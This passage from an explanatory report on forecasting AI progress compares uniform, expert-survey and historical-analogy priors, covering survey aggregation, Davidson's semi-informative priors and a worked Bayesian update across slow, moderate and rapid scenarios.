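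Some of the fitted curves badly misrepresent what the respondent believed. In one of Adamczewski's examples, the respondent thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve makes it 99.98% likely. The fitting procedure minimised the squared difference between probabilities, so this counted as a small error, even though the odds rose from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

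Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the average. Curve fitting is therefore the least worrying of the four steps, if the modeller uses only the combined curve and does not rely on it for very small or very large probabilities.

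### Combining the answers

The last step matters much more. Suppose five experts give the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 as 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. An analyst can combine them by taking the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. To use the geometric mean, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The second row of the table shows the results if the most sceptical expert says 0.01% instead of 1%.

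| Invented answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 80% | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 80% | 25% | 10% | 6% |

In the first row, changing only the rule for combining the experts' answers moves the prior from 10% (median) to 25% (mean). After evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of rapid progress, the posterior is 25% with the median, 32% with the geometric mean and about 50% with the mean.

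The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the expert who said 80% and hardly changes whether the sceptic said 1% or 0.01%. In the geometric mean of odds, those two answers differ by a factor of about a hundred. This sensitivity is appealing if the sceptic has good reasons for such an extreme number, but much less so if they only meant "very unlikely". The method also fails when someone answers 0%, because the product of the odds is then zero whatever the others think. Many of the curves in the 2023 survey reach 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not use the method without first replacing the extreme values.

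Trying different replacements showed how much the ordinary mean ignores. The ordinary mean and the geometric mean of odds came close only when Adamczewski raised every probability below about 10% to 10% and lowered every one above about 90% to 90%. That is a drastic change to a survey in which half of the respondents had to name the years for exactly those two probabilities.

Another way to combine the answers is to average the years instead of the probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the median number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 70, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

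Grace and colleagues combined respondents' probabilities by taking the mean, and Adamczewski took the median. With these data, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean for the near future and higher ones for the distant future. The reason is clearest for full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, where many respondents answered close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so the mean is a value that almost nobody gave. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely because it gives the same answer whether one combines years or probabilities.

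Unlike means, experts' median probabilities for several scenarios may not add up to 100%, a problem that does not arise with a single yes-or-no event. Suppose three experts give slow, moderate and rapid progress the probabilities 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70. The median for each scenario is 20%, so the medians add up to 60%. The analyst has to rescale them to add up to 100%, as with the ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected.

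Whichever rule is used to combine the forecasts, a single curve hides the experts' disagreement. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, automation by 2048 has a 20% probability, but a quarter of the experts gave it less than 1% and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around their forecast is compatible with this disagreement, because it shows how precisely they know the average opinion of AI researchers. A larger sample improves that precision even if nobody agrees.

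### Three scenarios and a predicted vote

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to the form a scenario model needs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In the first survey, in mid-2025, the experts considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

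In the slow scenario, AI can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday, but it rarely solves difficult research problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The moderate scenario lies in between. On average, the experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 28% and the rapid scenario 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

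Panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute first published these predictions as probabilities of the scenarios, which made them look usable as a prior. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may well have a 90% chance of winning.

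The predicted vote share could differ greatly from the expert's own probability. Suppose an expert thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 15% will choose it even if progress is not. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20% probability should then predict a vote share of 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15%, or 29%. Under the same assumptions, the published vote share of 23% corresponds to a probability of only 11%. If the expert instead expects the panel to be unanimous and right, the probability is also 23%. Some panelists may also have misread the question and given their own probability.

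One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended the design on the grounds that nobody can objectively settle in 2030 whether progress was "moderate", but the institute can count the panel's votes and so reward accurate predictions. The author also argued that the results could be read as the probability that each scenario would best match reality. But in December 2025 the institute corrected its wording, and it now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction was right, though a modeller can still use 28%, 49% and 23% as a prior, but only by adding an assumption about how the panel will vote.

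Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress and that respondents couldn't choose stagnation. The institute's author replied that "best match" includes anything slower than the slow scenario, and that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Some panelists complained instead that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. The answers therefore mix disagreement about the present with disagreement about the future. Anyone who treats stagnation as a separate scenario can't take its probability from this survey.

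The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. On these figures, each percentage point of probability that a modeller moves from slow to rapid progress adds 0.08 points to the overall risk. Reading the 23% for rapid progress as 11%, and giving the difference to slow progress, would lower the risk by about one percentage point.

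An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. In answers from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert's central date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a central date of 2047.

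The 2050 date assumes that the vote happens at all. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does turns the 50% chance by 2050 into 40%, and the overall probability reaches 50% only in about 2057. That figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. It is about ten years later than the 2047 date from Grace and colleagues, even though the panel's definition is easier to meet, since it covers only work that is mainly non-physical and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a human. The two results don't contradict each other, because the surveys asked different people and the panel's question requires a majority to agree that the milestone has passed. But it would be a mistake for a modeller to treat both dates as estimates of the same event.

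### Lists of options and ways of writing numbers

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people lean towards giving each listed option an equal probability. They suspect that people typically start from a uniform "ignorance prior" and adjust too little for what they know. An expert-survey prior may therefore contain some of the uniform prior the modeller was trying to avoid, and so may also depend on how many scenarios the survey lists.

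Clemen and Ulu model the effect in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* as a weighted mixture. In its simplest form,

stated probability = (1 − w) × the person's own judgement + w × 1/n

where n is the number of options and w is the strength of the bias. Suppose an expert's own judgement gives rapid progress 10% and w is 0.3. On a list of two options, "rapid" and "not rapid", the expert will say 22%. On a list of three they will say 17%, and on a list of six, 12%. The value of w here is invented, and a modeller who wanted to correct for the bias would have to estimate it, for instance by giving different lists to different halves of the sample.

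The tournament's organisers found a much larger effect when they changed the format of a question for members of the public. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the result in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Several hundred people first answered in percentages, and put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%. The organisers then gave the same people examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, such as dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answers fell by a factor of 750,000 to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and by a factor of 600,000 to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

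The lower numbers are not necessarily people's true beliefs, because the list of examples may have pulled their answers down, just as a percentage scale may have kept them up. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have wanted to say "as unlikely as possible" and had no number in mind. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who in an interview described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

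At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees guessed that the effect would be smaller among them, since experts mostly have settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed, but guessed that even an effect a thousand times smaller could matter a great deal. The format of the question could matter more than everything else in the survey for a scenario in which AI kills everyone, but it probably matters much less for a scenario with a probability between 20% and 60%, because people have more practice with such numbers.

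### How accurate the experts have been

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, which makes it possible to check this kind of prior. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) covers 38 questions that the 169 participants answered in 2022. Several concerned AI, including three about scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks and one about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

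| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts. This factor greatly overstates the evidence because the four outcomes are not independent. They all resulted from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

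Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat simply extending the current trend or assuming no change. The median of everyone's forecasts did not beat extending the trend either, but it was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to use a whole panel rather than a favourite expert.

Later results suggest shifting a survey prior towards rapid progress, but one such result comes from a small test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A system scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems,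 so the system had solved five of them.

The size of any correction is a guess. People who expect human-level AI before 2030 tend to predict higher benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, so fast progress on benchmarks is some evidence for their view. But someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades. The tournament results can't be used to correct estimates of catastrophic risk, because participants who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about the long term as those who did badly.

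### Counting the same evidence twice

Experts have already read the news when they answer a survey, so a modeller who updates on the same news counts it twice. The forecaster in the earlier example gave 20% to the claim that AI would do most AI research by the end of 2030, and moved to 43% after a laboratory's announcement with a Bayes factor of 3. If all experts reasoned like this, they would answer 43% in a survey taken after the announcement. A modeller who adopted 43% as a prior and applied the factor of 3 again would get 69%, despite having no more evidence than the experts had.

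A survey prior should therefore be dated to when people answered. The answers that Grace and colleagues published in a journal in October 2025 are from October 2023. Treating them as the experts' view in 2025 would leave out two years of evidence. Updating them on the release of ChatGPT would count that evidence twice, because the respondents had known about it for almost a year, and it may partly explain why their dates moved.

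The probabilities taken from a survey also change as time passes. The 2023 forecast gives a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without such machines, the chance by 2047 falls to 40/90, or 44%, before the modeller considers any other events since the survey.

Sometimes new evidence appears while a survey is still open. Between 20 April and 11 May, panelists in the spring 2026 survey predicted, among other things, the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

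Only panelists who answered in the last few days of the survey could have taken this result into account. The cleanest solution would be to separate the answers by date. Without the dates, a modeller can calculate the posterior with and without updating on the result, and report both. The result's Bayes factor should be modest, because the experts already expected AI to reach roughly this level within the year and the only surprise was how early it did.

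In principle, a modeller could also remove evidence from a survey by dividing the experts' odds by the Bayes factor they had used. Dividing the odds for 43% by 3 brings the probability back to 20%. Surveys seldom report that factor, but asking a panel the same questions again gives some idea of how much the news has changed people's views. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A modeller who starts from the 2025 answers and thinks the evidence from those nine months justifies a far larger change would need to explain why they disagree with the panel about that evidence.

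## Priors taken from historical analogies

When experts state a probability in a survey, they mix what they know about earlier technologies with what they think of today's AI, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A forecaster who starts from history can keep them apart. They first decide which past efforts are comparable, which is the hard part, and work out how often those efforts succeeded. They look at benchmark scores and laboratory announcements only after that, which makes it easier to avoid counting evidence twice.

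### From past cases to a probability

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI will reach some milestone within ten years, and picks four earlier technologies as the reference class. Researchers developed two of them, after 20 and 40 years of work, and are still working on the other two after 50 and 90 years. That makes two successes in 200 years of work, or 1% a year, and about 10% over ten years.

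A forecaster who left out the two unfinished technologies would count two successes in 60 years and get 29%. This is an easy mistake because historians write mostly about the technologies that worked.

The last step is to adjust for differences between AI and the earlier cases. For instance, AI may have twice as many researchers as those fields had. Doubling the historical rate to account for this assumes that twice as many people make progress twice as fast, which is doubtful if they duplicate each other's work or if the easiest discoveries come first.

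### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, carries out all of these steps. He wrote it before ChatGPT, and his main figures are estimates, as of the end of 2020, of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI.

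He keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research produces AGI, which Laplace's rule sets at 50%. The others are the date when serious attempts began, the definition of an attempt (a "trial"), and the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is

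1/(N + n/v)

With a first-trial probability of 1/100, 50 failures lower the estimate to 1/150 if v is 1 and to 1/600 if v is 0.1. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/600 is too large, since 50 years of failure would not be very surprising. If v is 10, even 100 failures lower the estimate only to 1/110, which he thinks is too small a drop, since a century of failure would be somewhat surprising. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

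He chooses the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
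| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For ambitious technologies, Davidson lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. If the list were representative, a project would have even odds of success within 75 years, which would give a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list leaves out failures, and if there had been one long-running failure for every success, only about a quarter of the projects would have succeeded within 75 years, and the chance by 2036 would be about 5%. Davidson allows for this bias in his conservative estimate of 1/300.

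The technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on the first-trial probability. If applying the same method to all of them predicted an implausible number of breakthroughs in the next decade, that probability would have to be lower. The conjectures have the best data, because the research group AI Impacts had recorded how long they took to resolve. However, Davidson doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

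He considers all four arguments weak and combines them by judgement. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 as his best guess, and thinks others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

### Results for 2036

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N corresponds to b = N − 1 virtual failures. The formula from the section on uniform priors, m/(b + n + m), then gives the chance of AGI by 2036, with 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 years still to come:

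1/1000: 16/(999 + 64 + 16) = 16/1079, about 1.5%

1/300: 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, about 4%

1/100: 16/(99 + 64 + 16) = 16/179, about 9%

Epoch AI's guide to the report mistakenly gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, but 4% is his result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make that result 15%.

Counting each year as one trial gives a year with a few dozen researchers the same weight as a year with many thousands. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He assumes that research effort grows by 4.3% a year in a typical field, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and by 11% in AI, roughly the growth rate of published AI papers. Trials then come about 2.6 times as fast in AI as in a typical field. The 64 past years count as 164 and the 16 future years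 as 41, so with b still at 299, the chance by 2036 is 41/504, or about 8%.

He gets a higher figure, 15%, when each trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. That computing power had grown especially fast because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it. He averages results from several methods and two assumptions about the cost of the largest training run by 2036, a conservative $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion. The conservative assumption soon proved too low. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

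The table starts from a baseline of 4%, which assumes a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and one trial a year. It then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 1.5% to 8.9% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 2 | 3.6% to 4.7% |
| Start date | 1650 to 2000 | 2.3% to 4.8% |
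| Definition of a trial | Year, research effort, computing power | 4%, 8%, 15% |

Among the inputs that come from historical analogy, the first-trial probability matters most. The definition of a trial matters about as much, although the 15% for computing power also reflects a later start date. Davidson gives that date half the weight in the calculation. The start date alone has little effect when the first-trial probability is low, because the forecaster already expected many years of failure.

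Davidson's central estimate gives years, research effort and computing power an initial weight of 30% each and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. After he updates these weights on the failure to develop AGI by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8%. More cautious and more aggressive inputs give 1% and 18%. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition.

A forecaster using this prior today would start at 4.6% instead of 8%, because AGI did not arrive before the end of 2025. They should then update on everything the isolated person did not hear about, including the progress of language models. Raising 4.6% to 50% would take a combined Bayes factor of about 21.

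### How slowly failure corrects the prior

Suppose that in 1956 one forecaster gave AGI a 1/2 chance of arriving in the first year and another gave it 1/300, a 150-fold difference. If each prior includes one virtual success, then at the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, their estimates for the following year are 1/72 and 1/370, which still differ by a factor of about five.

The two forecasters' estimates come within 10% of each other when (300 + n)/(2 + n) falls to 1.1, which takes about 2,980 years of failure. Two forecasters who started at 1/300 and 1/1000, both within Davidson's preferred range, would need 6,700 years.

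Seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the annual probability from 1/2 to 1/72 for a forecaster who starts with Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 for one who always expected AGI to take centuries. That record is therefore a good argument against Laplace's rule but a weak one against the second forecaster. Anyone who uses this framework and gets a probability for 2036 far below 5% must have started with a low first-trial probability.

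Davidson initially gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. The 64 failures up to 2020 change the weights only to 39% and 61%, a Bayes factor of about 1.5. The laboratory announcement in this report's first example had a Bayes factor of 3, so one such announcement would outweigh those 64 years of failures.

The failure to build AGI so far limits how high the estimate can go. According to a footnote in the older copy of the report at Open Philanthropy, if trials are counted in years from 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed about 20%, however easy the forecaster originally thought AGI would be. If the forecaster also allows a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, a higher first-trial probability can lower the estimate, because it makes the failures more surprising and so stronger evidence that AGI cannot be built at all. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives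 7.9% by 2036, while 1/10 gives 5.9%.

### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and these can have very different success rates. Statisticians have no general rule for choosing among them. This reference class problem is similar to the difficulty with uniform priors, where the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities.

Another footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the report lists other classes that academic reviewers suggested, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation. Their examples of the last class were computers, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Babbage to Turing took roughly a century, and using that as the median time to success gives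 a 9% chance of AGI by 2036. The Greeks to the Wright brothers took more than 2,000 years, which gives less than 1%. The probabilities from these two examples of the same class therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson says he tried to reduce the problem by including some reference classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. This protects against picking only the cases that support a favourite conclusion. It also makes a moderate result likely, so his moderate result is weak evidence that he chose the right classes.

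Membership in his main class also depends on expert opinion. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement, defines a technology as "feasible" if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a number of decades. The historical prior is therefore not fully independent of the expert-survey prior, and agreement between them does not amount to two separate confirmations.

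Hindsight can also distort the choice of prior. In the forum discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader defended Laplace's rule, which gives a first-trial probability of 50%. Davidson agreed that the optimism of early AI researchers was some reason for a higher first-trial probability, though not one that high. He also conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived might have made his range too low. If so, he counted the same failures twice, in choosing the first-trial probability and again in updating it.

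### What the reviewers objected to

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser questioned the assumption that each year is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, and later researchers build on earlier work. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it hardly affects the result. He tried models in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, keeping the probability of success within the first 100 years the same. Requiring two tasks raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 tasks raises it to 6.9%, because success becomes less likely in the first years and more likely later.

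This reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many tasks remain. Using Laplace's 50% first-trial probability for each task, Davidson gets a 20% chance by 2036 if one task remains and 0.8% if three independent tasks remain. Someone who can name three unrelated unsolved problems therefore has good reason to choose a probability far below his estimate. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since one advance in AI often helps with several problems.

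Other objections concerned how the report expresses uncertainty. Davidson later summarised criticisms by Hájek and Strasser and by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern as saying that his numbers were too precise and that he should have used more than one probability measure. A single figure of 8% looks the same whether it comes from thousands of similar cases or from four weak analogies. Davidson replied that these criticisms do not show whether 8% is too high or too low. He had also written in the report that only the first significant figure of his results was meaningful. That deals with false precision, but the range of 1–18% gives readers a better idea of how weak the analogies are than 8% alone.

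The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining that mathematical papers often scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to search for them. In this case, the most important one to find is the first-trial probability.

Davidson also answers the worry that his method would give too much probability to absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. He would give such events a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start date and a greater chance of being impossible, since no serious scientific field is trying to bring them about. This is reasonable, but it relies on the forecaster's judgement of what is absurd, rather than on the formula, to prevent absurd results.

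### Other analogies and the scenarios they favour

Davidson's classes mostly concern when AGI might arrive. Other analogies concern how suddenly a technology improves or how quickly it changes the economy, and they favour different scenarios.

| Analogy | Relevant history | Scenario it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | Machines transformed production over many decades | Slow change at first, very large in the end |
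| Electrification | Factories needed about 40 years to make full use of electric power | Slow spread |
| Computing | Chips improved quickly and steadily, with delayed effects on productivity | Moderate progress |
| Jumps in technological trends | A few inventions were far ahead of the earlier trend | Usually moderate, occasionally rapid |
| Accelerations of economic growth | Farming and industry each made growth many times faster | Rapid, once an acceleration begins |

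The steady growth of the American economy is the best argument for the slower scenarios. Davidson notes that income per person has grown at a very consistent rate for 150 years. Electricity and computers both spread during that time without pushing growth far above its trend. But several models fitted to thousands of years of world output predict that growth will speed up considerably this century.

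Hanson has estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to about three months. Because such jumps are so rare, their annual probability depends on how the forecaster counts the years. Two jumps in about 10,000 years give a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.2% over a decade. Davidson gives more weight to years with more technological progress, which raises the annual chance of a transformative development to about 1 in 130, or 7% over a decade. Both calculations use the same events, but their results differ by a factor of more than 30.

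In 2020 AI Impacts reported ten inventions or events that had each put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, abruptly multiplied the explosive energy available per kilogram. AI Impacts searched for trends likely to contain such jumps, so its count does not give the rate for technologies in general. But the cases do show that a prior giving sudden jumps zero probability would be wrong.

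### Whether AI will spread like earlier technologies

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to need similar changes before AI can transform them. They also expect these organisations to be cautious because mistakes would have serious consequences.

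"AI as Normal Technology" cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a job around one. The survey is fairly good evidence about the first two years after ChatGPT, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

Companies' spending on AI has grown much faster than one would expect from the analogy with electricity. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in one quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $45 billion in early May. Companies that already have billions in revenue very rarely double it in a year, so a forecaster using such companies as the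 reference class would have expected far less growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that revenue measures what customers pay, and that factory owners also bought electric motors long before they reorganised their factories. But the speed of AI purchases still counts against a strict comparison with electricity. Customers can start using AI over an internet connection, while factories first needed wiring and new machines.

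The strongest objection to the analogy is that AI can help to improve AI. Electricity did not design better power stations. Davidson uses a standard model of research, in which A is the level of a technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later research. If φ is positive, each discovery makes the next one easier, and if it is negative, discoveries get harder. For past technologies, L depended on how many people entered the field. Once AI systems do research, L also grows with A. If it grows in proportion, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ, so as A grows, that rate rises when φ is positive and falls when φ is negative.

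The value of φ again depends on the reference class. When technology and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, φ equals 1 minus the researchers' growth rate divided by the technology's. The number of American researchers grew by about 4.3% a year while the productivity of the economy grew by roughly 1–2%, so φ for the economy is well below zero. For computer chips, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers grew by about 7% a year while density grew by about 35%, so φ is about 0.8. The feedback would speed up AI research if it resembles the chip industry, but would fade if it resembles the economy as a whole. Even in the favourable case, a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress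 back.

Evidence from the last two years suggests that the feedback loop has begun. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests computer programs, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The reduction was small, but an AI system had found a way to train other AI systems faster. A year later, METR's three-hour result for Mythos doubled the previous record for software tasks. These results make the feedback loop more plausible because much AI research consists of such tasks, but neither measures how much faster research as a whole has become.

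Davidson's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the feedback could matter. With his best-guess first-trial probability and trials counted in years, the chance of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%. If AI let researchers fit ten years' worth of trials into every year, those ten years would count as 100 trials and the chance would be 100/469, or 21%. The factor of ten is invented, but it changes the result more than moving from one end of Davidson's range for the first-trial probability to the other.

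The case for feedback concerns what AI will be able to do, whereas most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how quickly people will put it to use. A scenario defined by abilities, like the rapid scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, could come true while hospitals and courts work much as they do now. A forecaster can therefore use one analogy for abilities and another for adoption. Suppose they give rapid progress in abilities by 2030 a 30% probability and, from the history of electrification, think there is a 20% chance that the economy would change as quickly if that progress happened. Their prior for a rapidly transformed economy by 2030 is then 6%.

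## The same evidence under three priors: a worked comparison

A forecaster can see how much the choice of prior matters by updating each of the three priors on the same evidence. This example uses scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, described much as they are in the LEAP survey. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days.

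The uniform prior gives each scenario 1/3. The survey prior is 39% slow, 47% moderate and 14% rapid, the rounded averages of economists' answers in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The analogy prior is 70%, 25% and 5%, in the same order. These last figures are illustrative, not calculated from a count of past cases, and represent the expectation that AI will develop about as slowly as most earlier technologies did.

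### Updating on one finding

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a finding was 20% probable by now if the world is heading for slow progress, 40% if moderate and 80% if rapid. These likelihoods are invented, but only their ratio, 1:2:4, affects the result, so 10%, 20% and 40% would give the same answer.

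| Prior | Scenario | Prior probability | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Slow | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 | 14% |
| | Moderate | 0.333 | 2 | 0.667 | 29% |
| | Rapid | 0.333 | 4 | 1.333 | 57% |
| | Total | 1 | | 2.333 | 100% |
| Survey | Slow | 0.39 | 1 | 0.39 | 21% |
| | Moderate | 0.47 | 2 | 0.94 | 50% |
| | Rapid | 0.14 | 4 | 0.56 | 30% |
| | Total | 1 | | 1.89 | 100% |
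| Analogy | Slow | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 50% |
| | Moderate | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 36% |
| | Rapid | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 14% |
| | Total | 1 | | 1.40 | 100% |

Each posterior is the product divided by the total for that prior. Rapid progress has a posterior probability of 57%, 30% or 14%, depending on the prior, and each prior makes a different scenario the most probable.

The probability of the moderate scenario falls from 33% to 29% under the uniform prior but rises under the other two. A scenario gains probability only if its likelihood is above the average for that prior, which is the total in the table. Moderate progress has a likelihood of 2, which is below the uniform prior's average of 2.33 but above the averages for the other two. So two people can agree on how likely a finding is under each scenario and still disagree about whether it makes moderate progress more likely.

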